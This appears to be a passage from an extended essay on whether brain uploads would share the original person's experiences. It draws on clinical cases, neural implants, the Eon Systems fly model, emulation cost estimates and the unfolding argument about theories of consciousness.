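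Bermond and colleagues suspect that Hohmann's method produced the decline. He asked patients to describe a particularly notable emotion from before the injury but only a comparable one from afterwards, which could make the later one seem weaker. He also did the interviews himself and expected a decline. But Bermond and colleagues' own results depend on memory too, and memories of feelings are easy to influence. When the researchers told patients at the end of the study that most theories of emotion stress feedback from the body, about a fifth changed their minds about how their own emotions had changed. An upload would have the same difficulty judging whether fear feels the way it used to.

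Later research hasn't settled the disagreement. Moro, Beccherle and colleagues (2023), in *Massive body-brain disconnection consequent to spinal cord injuries drives profound changes*, reviewed 59 studies of thinking and emotion. Few measured how intense emotions are, and their results were inconsistent. The review lists Bermond and colleagues' study as finding a reduction, but its patients didn't report one overall. In a 2002 experiment the review describes, people with spinal injuries rated emotional pictures much as other people did, even though their skin didn't show the usual response to unpleasant ones. But in a smaller experiment, ten patients had trouble judging their own reactions to frightening and anger-provoking scenes, though they recognised emotions in faces normally, according to *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista,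 2016).

Losing contact with the body may also affect experience in ways that are not measured by questions about emotion. In *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2012) compared 30 patients with 16 healthy people and found that the patients felt more detached from their bodies.

Even a complete spinal cord injury in the neck leaves the brain with some contact with the body. Hormones still reach it in the blood, and the vagus nerve carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut without passing through the spinal cord. According to *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, the injury also affects most of the central nervous system, with effects that include an overreactive response to threats. So strong emotion can survive the loss of much bodily feedback, but nobody has shown that it would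 survive losing all of it.

### When the body doesn't respond

In locked-in syndrome, brainstem damage leaves people awake and able to feel their bodies but unable to speak or move, except usually to look up and down. *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* describes a survey in which a majority of locked-in patients said they were happy and a minority were miserable. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reports that patients have a better quality of life than their carers and relatives assume.

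Surveys miss patients who can't or don't want to answer, and patients who are happy may still not feel the way they did before. The surveys are still good evidence that a rich emotional life doesn't require the ability to move. They are also a reason to distrust intuitions about what being an upload would be like, since people guess badly even about the lives of patients they care for.

Moro and colleagues report that locked-in patients have trouble recognising emotions in faces but not in scenes. Researchers found the reverse after spinal injury. The locked-in patients' difficulty with faces would make sense if people recognise expressions partly by copying them, which these patients can't do. But *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion* reports that people with Möbius syndrome, whose faces are paralysed from birth, recognise expressions and feel emotions normally. Perhaps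 people who have never been able to move their faces learn to recognise expressions another way.

Pure autonomic failure could be a better test of whether strong emotion needs a bodily response. In this rare disease, the nerves that automatically regulate blood pressure and other functions degenerate, and patients often faint when they stand up. The 11 patients in *Relationships Between Cardiovascular Autonomic Profile and Work Ability* all still had jobs, so the disease is compatible with a fairly normal mental life. But the study measured circulation and ability to work, not how strongly the patients felt emotions.

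Parkinson's disease can also weaken the body's automatic responses. Balconi, Pala and colleagues (2016), in *Facial feedback and autonomic responsiveness reflect impaired emotional processing in Parkinson's Disease*, showed emotional pictures to 20 patients and 34 healthy people. The patients had impaired automatic responses but rated the pictures normally. In *Beyond shallow feelings of complex affect*, however, patients reported less intense tenderness and amusement. The weaker amusement was associated with urinary symptoms, which are a sign of trouble in the nerves that control automatic responses. Parkinson's also damages the brain directly, so neither result isolates the body's contribution.

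### Blocking a psychedelic

Chemistry can change experience much more than these injuries do. Psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), LSD and mescaline all act on a serotonin receptor called 5-HT2A. Another drug, ketanserin, blocks this receptor. According to *Trip killers*, a review of ways to end a psychedelic experience, taking ketanserin beforehand prevents the immediate effects of all three drugs.

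Ketanserin also works after the experience has begun. In *Ketanserin Reverses the Acute Response to LSD*, Becker, Klaiber and colleagues (2022) gave healthy volunteers LSD and, an hour later, either ketanserin or a placebo. The effects lasted 8.5 hours with the placebo and about 3.5 hours with ketanserin. Ketanserin didn't change how the body processed LSD, so the volunteers still had LSD in their bodies when the effects wore off early, but it could no longer act on the receptor as before.

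A wiring diagram captures none of this. To reproduce it, an emulation would need to include at least the receptor, its locations and its effects on each neuron, and even that might not be enough. *Depression, Mindfulness, and Psilocybin* describes an experiment in which Carter and colleagues showed ten people a different image in each eye, which makes people see one image and then the other, switching every few seconds. Psilocybin slowed the switching. Ketanserin reduced the hallucinations but left the switching slow, so psilocybin probably slows it by a route other than the 5-HT2A receptor. If an emulation included only that receptor, simulated psilocybin might cause hallucinations without slowing the switching.

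Mistakes like these would usually affect what an upload did as well as what it felt. For example, an upload without the receptor would keep talking normally after a simulated dose of LSD, whereas a real dose would visibly distract the original person.

### People who cannot feel pain

Some people are born unable to feel pain because a mutation has left them without Nav1.7, one of the channels that let sodium into nerve cells. They also have no sense of smell, but they can feel touch. MacDonald, Sikandar and colleagues (2021), in *A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans*, removed the channel from the sensory nerves of mice and found that the pain nerves mostly still fired. Fewer of the nerve cells responded to a pinch, but painful heat set off about as much firing as in normal mice. The signals reached the spinal cord and mostly stopped there, because the nerve endings released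 too little of the chemical that passes them on.

The main cause was the body's own opioids. Nerve cells without the channel make more opioids and respond to them more strongly, which suppresses the release of the chemical. In slices of spinal cord from these mice, the nerve endings needed an electric current of at least 690 microamps to release any of it, compared with 279 in normal mice. After treatment with naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, they needed only 302. Injecting naloxone into the lower spine of living mice without the channel reversed 76 per cent of their insensitivity to heat.

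Minett, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Endogenous opioids contribute to insensitivity to pain in humans and mice lacking sodium channel Nav1.7*, gave naloxone to a woman who lacked the channel. She never noticed a painfully hot stimulus without the drug, but on naloxone she detected it 80 per cent of the time and mentioned pain in a leg she had broken several times. MacDonald and colleagues later tested naloxone on two men. It greatly increased the pain one of them felt and had no effect on the other.

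Three people are too few to show how often naloxone works. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification*, a 2026 review, also describes other mechanisms, including weaker firing in pain nerves grown from patients' cells. But the woman's response suggests her brain had been able to produce pain all along.

Suppose engineers uploaded this woman's brain and connected it to a standard simulated body. The missing channel affects pain mainly in nerves outside the brain, so the simulated body would send ordinary pain signals, and the upload might feel pain for the first time. If the engineers also copied her nerves without the channel but left out the extra opioids, the upload might still feel pain, because pain nerves have other sodium channels that can carry pain signals once opioids stop interfering. Smell would be easier to get right,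 because Nav1.7 is the only sodium channel in the endings of the smell nerves, and in mice naloxone doesn't restore the signals from them.

### How much body to simulate

Zanichelli and colleagues set out two positions on how much of the original body an emulation needs, without choosing between them. They are mainly interested in whether the emulation would keep the person's memories and identity, but most of the arguments also apply to how it would feel.

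People who want uploads to have close copies of their original bodies point out that the brain and spinal cord adapt to particular limbs and muscles. A pianist might therefore play badly with someone else's simulated arms. They also argue that hormones and other chemicals from the body constantly influence moods, drives and temperament, so an upload with a generic body could have a noticeably different character.

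The opposing view is that memories and personality are in the brain, while hormonal states come and go. People who lose limbs or receive cochlear implants remain themselves. The brain has orderly maps of the senses and muscles, which would give engineers somewhere to connect a simulated body. The emulated brain could then adapt to its new body, as patients adapt to their implants.

The clinical evidence supports this second view fairly well for limbs and movement. Patients with spinal injuries or locked-in syndrome can have strong emotions in bodies they can't move or can't feel. The evidence supports the view much less for body chemistry, because all these patients still have hormones in their blood. The brain's ability to adapt also depends on what the emulation includes. Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates of the computing power needed for a human brain leave out long-term learning, and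 an upload without long-term learning couldn't get used to a new body or form new memories.

One hope is that better simulated bodies will settle the debate by experiment. Programs such as OpenSim, which models muscles and bones, and MuJoCo, which models movement and contact with objects, could show whether an upload learns to walk in a different body. Researchers would also have to simulate the glands to find out whether it has the same temperament.

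### Correct wiring without hormones or slow neuromodulators

Engineers might upload a woman called Ana by copying every synapse at the right strength and modelling the fast signals that pass between neurons in milliseconds, but leave out hormones and the slower neuromodulators, such as serotonin, dopamine and oxytocin. Zanichelli and colleagues say that most current models also leave out neuromodulation.

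The effect of leaving out neuromodulators depends on how the engineers do it. If they set every neuromodulator to zero, the upload might never wake up. Acetylcholine helps keep the brain awake, and the mouse experiments on dendrites produced one effect of anaesthesia partly by blocking acetylcholine receptors. But engineers would more likely measure how living neurons respond and build those responses into the model, which would fix the neuromodulators at their levels during the measurements.

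A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what would go wrong. Suppose one of Ana's neurons responds to possible threats, and its firing rate is

gain × (input − threshold)

One night Ana hears a stair creak. She is calm, so the gain is 2. With an input of 10 and a threshold of 4, the neuron fires 2 × (10 − 4) = 12 times a second. The fright releases noradrenaline, another neuromodulator, which raises the gain to 3 for several minutes. When the stair creaks again, the neuron fires 3 × (10 − 4) = 18 times a second. In the upload, it fires 12 times a second both times, because the first creak doesn't make the upload more alert, even though none of its connections are faulty.

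The upload would have similar trouble with any state that normally outlasts the signals that caused it. Many of these states involve neuropeptides, a family of hundreds of signalling molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the brain has no specific way of clearing them, so their effects can last as long as the behaviour they regulate. Neuropeptides help control feeding, aggression and sleep in flies, and one of them, oxytocin, influences the bond between human mothers and newborn babies. The upload would therefore probably not get properly hungry or sleepy, and its mood would hardly change. It might recognise Ana's daughter and remember loving her without feeling any warmth. It would also learn poorly from rewards, because that kind of learning depends on dopamine. It might keep most of Ana's memories, her languages and much of what she sees.

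Hohmann's patients lost nerve signals from the body but kept their hormones, so they are only a rough guide to an upload that has the signals but lacks the hormones. One patient described his anger as "thinking mad, not shaking mad". The upload's simulated body could shake, but its anger might stop as soon as the argument did, because it would have no hormones to prolong it.

Ana's friends would soon notice that the upload never got tired and was equally cheerful at parties and funerals. Because it functions differently from Ana, the dancing-qualia argument gives no reason to expect its experiences to match hers. The engineers could improve the match by tracking how much of each neuromodulator the neurons release, how far it spreads, how long it lasts and what it does to each type of receptor. Finding the right values would be hard, since sensors that work in living brains exist for only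 a small fraction of these chemicals. Friends might also miss small errors, such as the upload being slightly less cheerful than Ana. The upload might miss them too, given how readily the spinal patients changed their minds about their own emotions.

The clinical cases show what experience varies with in humans, but they can't settle whether an upload that was as jumpy, hungry and affectionate as the original person would feel these things as that person did. Functionalists and biological naturalists would still disagree, because the cases don't separate a molecule's role from its material. A person without the protein Nav1.7, for example, lacks both the protein and everything it does. Psilocybin, LSD and mescaline are different molecules with similar effects, which suggests that a drug's exact chemistry matters less than what it does to the receptor, but in every case the receptor was part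 of a living cell. To separate role from material, someone would have to give a person a non-biological part that did the same job and ask what had changed.

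## Electronic devices in brains and emulations that run today

Many people already have an electronic device that does a job living cells used to do. A cochlear implant takes over from damaged sensory cells in the inner ear by turning sound into electrical pulses for the hearing nerve. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness* notes that deaf people can hear again this way. This is weak evidence about uploads, because the hearing nerve and the whole brain are still alive, and hardly anyone thinks that experiences of sound occur in the inner ear. Testing whether experience needs living neurons would require a device that replaces neurons that help to produce the experience. Brain implants have moved closer to this, but nobody has reported replacing such neurons in a person.

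### Implants in the visual cortex

*Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, 2021) describes a 57-year-old woman who had been completely blind for 16 years. For six months she had a grid of 96 electrodes, each 1.5 millimetres long, in her visual cortex. A small current through an electrode could make her see a phosphene, a spot of light. This worked with 88 of the 96. The phosphenes were usually white and looked like pinpoints at arm's length, and more current made them brighter but not bigger.

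Many blind people see phosphenes without any stimulation. Just after the operation the woman saw one every five to ten seconds, so the team had to check that she could tell these from the ones the electrodes caused. They played her a tone 1,500 times and sent a current with 1,000 of the tones. She reported a phosphene on 947 of the trials with a current and on 23 of the 500 without.

Building pictures out of phosphenes was harder. When the team stimulated two electrodes at once, she saw two separate spots only 23.6 per cent of the time, and one larger spot the rest of the time. After training, she could recognise letters such as I, L, C, V and O, according to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*.

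The same electrodes also recorded nearby neurons, whose activity didn't always match what she saw. In one test the team sent the same current through one electrode ten times. The neurons around it fired more after the stimulation, but she saw a phosphene only the last four times. In some other trials she saw something faint even though the neurons at every stimulated electrode had become less active. So the local response alone didn't determine whether she had an experience. That fits theories on which a signal has to spread or loop back before anyone is aware of it. However, an electrode picks up only the cells closest to it, and activity a little further away may have differed.

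Klatzmann and Doerig apply their point about untestable claims to this woman. If biology matters regardless of what it does, they say, she might have reported the phosphenes without experiencing them. I don't think her case is that much of a problem for biological naturalists. Her implant did the work of her eyes and optic nerves, not of her visual cortex. A biological naturalist can believe her report, because the electrodes only supplied current and living neurons did all the later processing.

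Later implants have lasted longer. *Wireless Intracortical Visual Prosthesis (ICVP) without intracranial cabling* reports that 366 of a blind participant's 400 electrodes still worked after three years. When a camera controlled the electrodes, the participant could tell horizontal from vertical stripes as fine as 2.4 cycles per degree of the visual field, compared with about 30 for good natural sight. Oddly, performance improved when the system paused the stimulation for more than half of each second. A second participant has 512 electrodes, and a third received 544 in May, according to Illinois Tech's *Third Successful Implantation of Wireless Visual Prosthesis* (2026).

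The Orion implant has only 60 electrodes, which rest on the surface of the brain. Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics* (2026) describes six-year results from a trial in six blind people, who located objects and detected movement better when the device was on. Elon Musk's company Neuralink is developing another visual implant, Blindsight. According to Realitatea's *Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare* (2026), the company had not yet tested it in people when Musk said in early December that it was coming soon. All of these devices send signals into a living visual cortex, so better ones would bring richer artificial vision without testing whether silicon can do what the cortex does.

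*The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 65-year-old man who unexpectedly regained some sight after surgeons implanted a similar grid. He had been blind for more than three years after damage to both optic nerves. Two days after the implantation, while the team was testing the first electrodes, he said he could see people moving near him, and he correctly described the position of a researcher's arms every time. Over the following months he learned to read large letters with the implant switched off. Eighteen months after surgeons removed it, his sight was still 11 times sharper than before the implantation.

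Alfaro and colleagues studied only one patient, so they can't show that the stimulation restored his sight. His optic nerves had probably kept a few working fibres, since one pupil still responded very slightly to light. But the case still raises a problem for attempts to learn about experience by adding electronics to a brain. Living tissue can change in response to a device, so a change in what a patient reports may come from the tissue rather than from the device's own contribution.

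### The hippocampal memory prosthesis

*Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* distinguishes prostheses that connect the brain to the outside world, such as cochlear and visual implants, from those that connect one part of the brain to another. The second kind has to read the signals of one group of neurons and produce the signals that another group would normally receive, which makes it much more like the chips in the neuron-replacement argument.

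Theodore Berger and colleagues built one for rats, as the review *Memory Prosthesis* describes. In the hippocampus, which helps to form new memories, neurons in an area called CA3 send signals to an area called CA1. The researchers blocked this link chemically and bridged it with a chip. The chip recorded spikes in CA3, predicted the spikes that CA1 would have produced, and stimulated CA1 accordingly. Its model of a CA1 neuron had five parts:

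1. Incoming spikes changed a simulated voltage.
2. The neuron's own earlier spikes changed it too.
3. The model added random noise.
4. It tracked the voltage below the level needed for a spike.
5. When the voltage crossed a threshold, the model produced a spike.

The rats succeeded in more than 90 per cent of trials in a memory task with the chip, and in fewer than 50 per cent without it. A fairly simple model of how neurons transform their inputs was therefore enough to restore one function of a missing link. This is the closest example here to a replacement, but the neurons on both sides of the link were alive, and the researchers measured the rats' choices, so we can't tell from the results whether remembering felt any different.

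The human version of the device stimulates the hippocampus without replacing any part of it. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes tests on people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (Beck, 2018) gives the number of patients as eight. They saw a picture and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from four or five. The team recorded the neurons' firing, fitted a model for each patient, and used it to stimulate CA1 while the patient looked at new pictures. Performance rose by 37 per cent over the patient's baseline. In a second test, with photographs that patients had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, it rose by 35 per cent. Hampson described the device as boosting the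 patients' own memory, not substituting for it.

A current might improve memory just by making someone more alert, so it is important to test whether the pattern of pulses matters. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) compared patterns that matched the patient's own brain activity for a picture with patterns that were random or belonged to a different kind of picture. The table gives the average percentage of pictures the patients later recognised.

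| Patients | No stimulation | Matching pattern | Mismatched pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history of head injury (11) | 70.6 | 81.1 | 71.9 |
| Repeated or milder head injuries (7) | 65.1 | 75.4 | 61.8 |
| Serious head injury (7) | 70.6 | 80.5 | 60.2 |

The matching patterns helped every group, while the mismatched ones had little benefit and may have harmed some people. The analysis left out pictures of buildings, for which one of the two kinds of stimulation had always made memory worse. Roeder and colleagues suspected the category was badly defined, since it included bridges as well as houses, but dropping it after seeing the results makes the device look more effective than it was.

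A follow-up to Hampson and colleagues' study had mixed results. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) gave 14 patients a fixed pattern of stimulation for each of five categories, such as animals or tools. Memory changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, and improved almost twice as often as it got worse. In patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, it changed in 37.9 per cent of combinations and improved more than four times as often as it got worse.

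Even a complete electronic hippocampus would be limited evidence about whether uploads would have experiences. People with severe damage to the hippocampus have great trouble forming new memories of events, but they are still conscious. If a patient with an electronic hippocampus remembered breakfast and said that the memory felt ordinary, a biological naturalist could reply that the feeling arose in the living cortex. The device would still support the case for uploading by showing that engineers could copy what a piece of brain does well enough for the rest of the brain to use it. That is the first premise of the replacement argument, and the rat experiment supports it for a single connection.

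### Worm and fly models

Emulations have the opposite limitation. They contain no living tissue at all, but so far they copy only part of what a brain does.

The worm *C. elegans* is the smallest case, with 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping its wiring cost about $16,500 per neuron, or roughly $5 million in total. Models based on that map now control simulated bodies and reproduce specific behaviours. But even for worms, no model includes everything that Asimov Press considers essential: the wiring, hormones and some non-neuronal cells, accurate activity, and connections that change with use. A computer that can run a model of the fly brain could easily run 302 neurons in much greater detail, but researchers lack measurements of how each cell behaves. They would like to get these by switching neurons on and off with light and recording the effects on the other neurons.

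Philip Shiu and colleagues published the best-known fly model in *Nature* in 2024. It has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from electron microscope images of an adult fruit fly's brain. Each model neuron is "leaky integrate-and-fire", meaning its state is essentially a single voltage. Incoming spikes raise or lower the voltage, which then leaks back towards its resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets.

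Suppose, using invented numbers, that a neuron fires when its voltage is 7 units above rest, and each excitatory synapse adds 0.5. A neighbour connected to it by ten synapses fires and adds 5, which isn't enough. If the neighbour fires again after half of that has leaked away, the voltage reaches 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 and the neuron fires. The fly model sets the strength of each connection from the number of synapses in the images, and sets whether it excites or inhibits from software's guess about which neurotransmitter the sending neuron releases.

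When the researchers activated the simulated taste neurons for sugar, activity spread through the network to neurons that control feeding. Asimov Press reports that the firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced the brain's part in grooming. A model built from wiring and very crude neurons can therefore predict some of what a fly's brain does. But feeding and grooming are fairly fixed responses to particular stimuli, and wiring probably predicts such responses best. A real fly's response to sugar also depends on how hungry it is, which this model doesn't include.

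### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a simulated body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" with 91 per cent "behavior accuracy". Andregg added that nobody knows what the fly experiences, but that the company takes seriously the possibility that it has experiences and is trying to give it a rich environment.

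Two days later the company published a much more cautious technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean simulated dust off its antennae, and then eats. Every 15 milliseconds the software passes information between the brain and the body:

1. Contact with sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
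2. The brain model calculates which neurons fire in response.
3. A few output neurons set simple commands, such as how fast to walk and which way to turn.
4. Separate controllers turn those commands into movements of a body with 87 joints, and the movements change what the fly senses next.

The third and fourth steps are the main reason to doubt that this is an upload. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. Eon uses only a few of them, and the team set by hand how strongly each affects the body. The controllers learned to walk by imitating recordings of real flies, so the lifelike leg movements come from this training and not from the fly's nervous system. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, the brain model is a candidate for an emulation, but the walking is a simulation, like the chatbot trained on a diary.

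The fly's vision has even less influence on its behaviour so far. Eon feeds the output of a separate model of the fly's visual system into the brain model, but describes the resulting activity as somewhat "decorative". The brain model also lacks hormones, most internal states and any way to learn. Andregg acknowledges that the fly can't form long-term memories.

The 91 per cent accuracy figure is hard to interpret because Andregg doesn't explain what counted as accurate. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gives 95 per cent, but for the earlier model without a body, and Eon's technical account gives no percentage. A score of 91 per cent for predicting which neurons control feeding would be impressive, but it wouldn't mean that the simulated fly does 91 per cent of what flies do. Eon warns against treating the work as proof that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's full range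 of behaviour.

Braathen, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, at first assumed that Eon had copied the fly's whole brain, and that the fly should therefore in theory feel pleasure and pain. After reading the technical account, Braathen doubted that it was a whole-brain emulation. This is one forum user's opinion, but it follows from Eon's own description of its system. "A partial brain model driving a simulated body" would have been a better description than "uploaded".

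The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a newer wiring diagram, published in June 2026, that covers the fly's entire nervous system and could fix part of the problem. It should let modellers trace signals from the brain to the neurons that move the body instead of choosing the connections by hand. It also suggests that local circuits control much of the fly's behaviour, which makes a few commands from the brain look like an even poorer substitute.

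### What the fly model has and lacks

The fly model comes closest to level 4 (spiking neurons) on Sandberg and Bostrom's list. It falls slightly short because level 4 includes synapses whose state changes, and the model's synapses are fixed. The model has none of the compartments of level 5 or the chemistry of level 6.

The model meets none of the proposed requirements for special hardware. It runs on ordinary processors, so it lacks the physical causal structure that integrated information theory requires, and nothing in the machine is alive or signals with chemicals. It also lacks the real large-scale electrical rhythms that Godfrey-Smith would want. The model neurons affect one another only through their synapses, so the model doesn't even calculate the diffuse electrical influences that he considers important.

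The fly model performs some of a fly's computations, so a computational functionalist who believes that flies have experiences might give the model a small chance of having them too. I would put that chance well below a real fly's. The model has no equivalent of hunger or sleepiness, it can't learn that something is bad, and what it sees hardly affects what it does. Many functionalist theories give a central role to at least one of these states or abilities. The model's lifelike walk shouldn't raise the estimate, because engineers trained it to walk like a real fly.

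The model is more useful as evidence about how much detail a copy needs. Andregg takes it to show how much the wiring captures on its own, and the visual model that Eon added gives this some support. Lappalainen and colleagues built that visual model from the wiring of 64 cell types and trained it to perform a visual task. It then predicted the activity of neurons throughout the fly's motion-detecting system. But training on the task had to make up for missing measurements, and nobody can write down a task that captures everything a human brain does.

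Zanichelli and colleagues would rather find out by experiment how much detail an emulation needs to reproduce the original's behavior and neural firing. They propose measuring wiring, activity and molecules in each animal, using worms, fish and flies, and then testing which details a model can do without, which could settle the question. Their report does not address consciousness.

### Larger brains

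A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. Asimov Press describes models of single brain regions, such as a column of visual cortex with 50,000 neurons. That column has fewer neurons than the fly model, and because a piece of cortex produces no behaviour by itself, researchers can check the model only by comparing its activity with that of real cortex.

The largest simulation by number of neurons is of a human brain. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). It ran at 1/120 of natural speed. The wiring came from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. Such a scan shows roughly how regions connect but not individual neurons, so the team had to guess the rest of the wiring. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

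This simulation has as many neurons as a human brain and calculates the activity of each one, but it doesn't reproduce a human's wiring, because its data about the individual go no deeper than the level of brain regions. The researcher's childhood memories presumably depend on connections that the scan didn't record. The simulation is therefore not an upload of the researcher, and even a functionalist has little reason to expect it to have the researcher's experiences. It is useful mainly for testing how much computing power it takes to simulate a human brain.

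### Scanning and computing for a mouse and a human

Scanning has become much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and paying people to check the software's tracing of neurons another $7–21 billion, for a total of $100–300 per neuron. Asimov Press now thinks someone could do it in about five years for $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron. The saving comes from three inventions: a gel that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, protein labels that give neurons distinct colours, and AI software that does much of the checking.

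That price is a projection. The lowest price that Zanichelli and colleagues report from actual projects is about $100 per neuron, for young zebrafish. At the projected price, a human brain would cost about $120 billion. The actual cost would probably be higher, because human neurons are larger and their branches are harder to trace.

The memory a computer needs is easier to estimate. Assuming it stores eight bytes per connection, it has enough space for the connection's strength and the identity of the receiving neuron. Correcting the Fudan figure gives 3,000 to 6,000 synapses per human neuron, and the table assumes the same for mice.

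| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Connections | 50 million | 210–420 billion | 260–520 trillion |
| Memory for the connections | 0.4 gigabytes | 2–3 terabytes | 2–4 petabytes |
| Cost of a wiring diagram | Already mapped | $100 million (projected) | $120 billion (at the same price per neuron) |

A simulation of a fly's brain fits easily on one GPU, while a simulation of a human brain would need thousands. Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the speed of the links between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw processing power does. One spike in a human neuron affects thousands of others, whose data may be spread across many machines.

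The Fudan simulation gives a rough idea of the total computing needed. Running it in real time would take about 120 times as much computing, and including all the synapses would multiply that by five to ten, for a total of 8 to 17 million GPUs of the same kind. Better chips and software should lower the number considerably, but the simulated neurons are simple, and an emulation that needed compartments, neuromodulators and learning would take far more computing.

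Money and computers also can't supply the missing measurements. No method can record individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. In mice, researchers can follow about a million cortical neurons, using a signal slower than the spikes themselves. In humans, they would have to infer almost every neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Asimov Press expects the first emulations of flies or fish larvae within years, and a human one probably within a few decades.

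Neuromorphic hardware wouldn't make the scan any cheaper, and it would limit how much engineers could save on equipment. An ordinary computer with enough memory could run a human brain very slowly on a modest number of processors. A machine in which every neuron had its own circuit would need all 86 billion circuits and hundreds of trillions of physical connections before it could run at any speed. The ordinary computer would therefore be cheaper, but if integrated information theory is right, an upload running on it would not have the original person's experiences. A fly would need only 140,000 circuits and 50 million connections, so engineers could probably run a fly on both kinds of machine long before they could run a human on either.

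## Whether only the study of brains could settle the question

If engineers ran the same emulated fly on an ordinary computer and on a neuromorphic machine, both flies would behave the same way, walking up to sugar and cleaning their antennae. Nobody could tell from watching them whether either fly felt anything. People who accept the brain-research claim think that every experiment on machines has this problem, and that only studies of human and animal brains can therefore show which physical features matter for experience.

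### The case for starting with brains

Each of us knows from our own case that a human brain can have experiences, and we assume that other people have them because they are built like us. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a review of research on conscious machines, gives this similarity as the reason we can trust what people report. *When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023) lists three conditions for believing someone's report of an experience: we have no reason to suspect a lie, the process that turns the experience into words is working, and the speaker resembles us in the ways that matter. An upload resembles us in how it processes information but not in what it is made of, and nobody knows which kind of resemblance matters.

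Theories of consciousness depend on people's reports of their own experience. For instance, researchers set the threshold of 0.31 on the perturbational complexity index by testing people who could say whether they had been conscious. If researchers can't trust the reports of a new kind of system, they can't use that system to calibrate a theory.

An upload's claim to have experiences is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that an upload of your friend has experiences, and it tells you that it loves the smell of your coffee. An accurate copy would probably say this whether or not it had experiences. If you think the remark is 99 per cent likely in either case, hearing it should leave your estimate at 50 per cent.

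But suppose you had expected an upload without experiences to talk differently, because whatever it lacked would also affect its behaviour. If you gave such an upload only a 20 per cent chance of making the remark, hearing it should raise your estimate to

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 83 per cent.

The value of an upload's report depends on what you think the missing biology did. Engineers could learn more from a complaint than from a report that everything seemed normal. If the upload said that coffee no longer smelled of anything, they would know they had left out something that affects what people say about smells.

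### Necessary in brains, or necessary everywhere?

All this is a good reason to start with brains, but what researchers learn from them may not apply to anything else, since calculators add without any of the biology that people need for addition. Klatzmann and Doerig similarly argue that although every conscious system we know of is biological, every one also lives on Earth, and nobody concludes from this that consciousness is impossible elsewhere.

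The calculator example shows that the inference is unreliable, but it doesn't show that experience is like addition. We can tell that a calculator adds by checking its answers, but checking an upload's answers would show only whether it talks like the original person.

### The unfolding argument

Some theories tie experience to how a system's parts are connected. According to integrated information theory (IIT), for example, a network in which signals flow only forward has no experience. According to recurrent processing theory, people become aware of what they see when signals loop back to earlier visual areas. In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger and colleagues argue that no experiment could support theories like these.

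Their argument relies on the fact that a network's loops can be removed without changing what the network does. For example, a network might keep a lamp on after someone presses a button. In one version, the unit that controls the lamp sends its output back to itself, so one press keeps the lamp on. In the other, no signal returns to a unit it has left. Each press travels down a chain of units, one unit per step, and the lamp is on if someone is pressing the button or any unit in the chain is active. With two units in the chain, the lamp stays on for three steps, matching the looped version for that long, and a longer experiment needs a longer chain. Replacing loops with chains is called unfolding.

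The argument then runs as follows:

1. Scientists study consciousness with physical measurements that they have checked against people's reports.
2. For any network with loops, there is a one-way network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same inputs and outputs without examining their internal workings.
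4. Scientists can't assume at the outset that certain internal workings indicate consciousness, because that is what they are trying to find out.
5. So a theory on which the loops themselves matter is false if it allows that the one-way network could be conscious, and untestable if it doesn't.

Stimulating the brain directly doesn't avoid the problem, because Doerig and colleagues count a pulse from an electrode as one more input. They imagine surgeons replacing the sound-processing parts of someone's brain with a one-way implant that sends the same spikes to the rest of the brain. The person would still talk about enjoying the sound of rain, and every experiment on what they could hear would give the same results as before the operation.

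Under IIT, a system could also have an experience that doesn't match its report. Engineers could insert a highly integrated component into a one-way network and then add another that cancels its effect on the output. With the right integrated component, the system could report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it was smelling ham.

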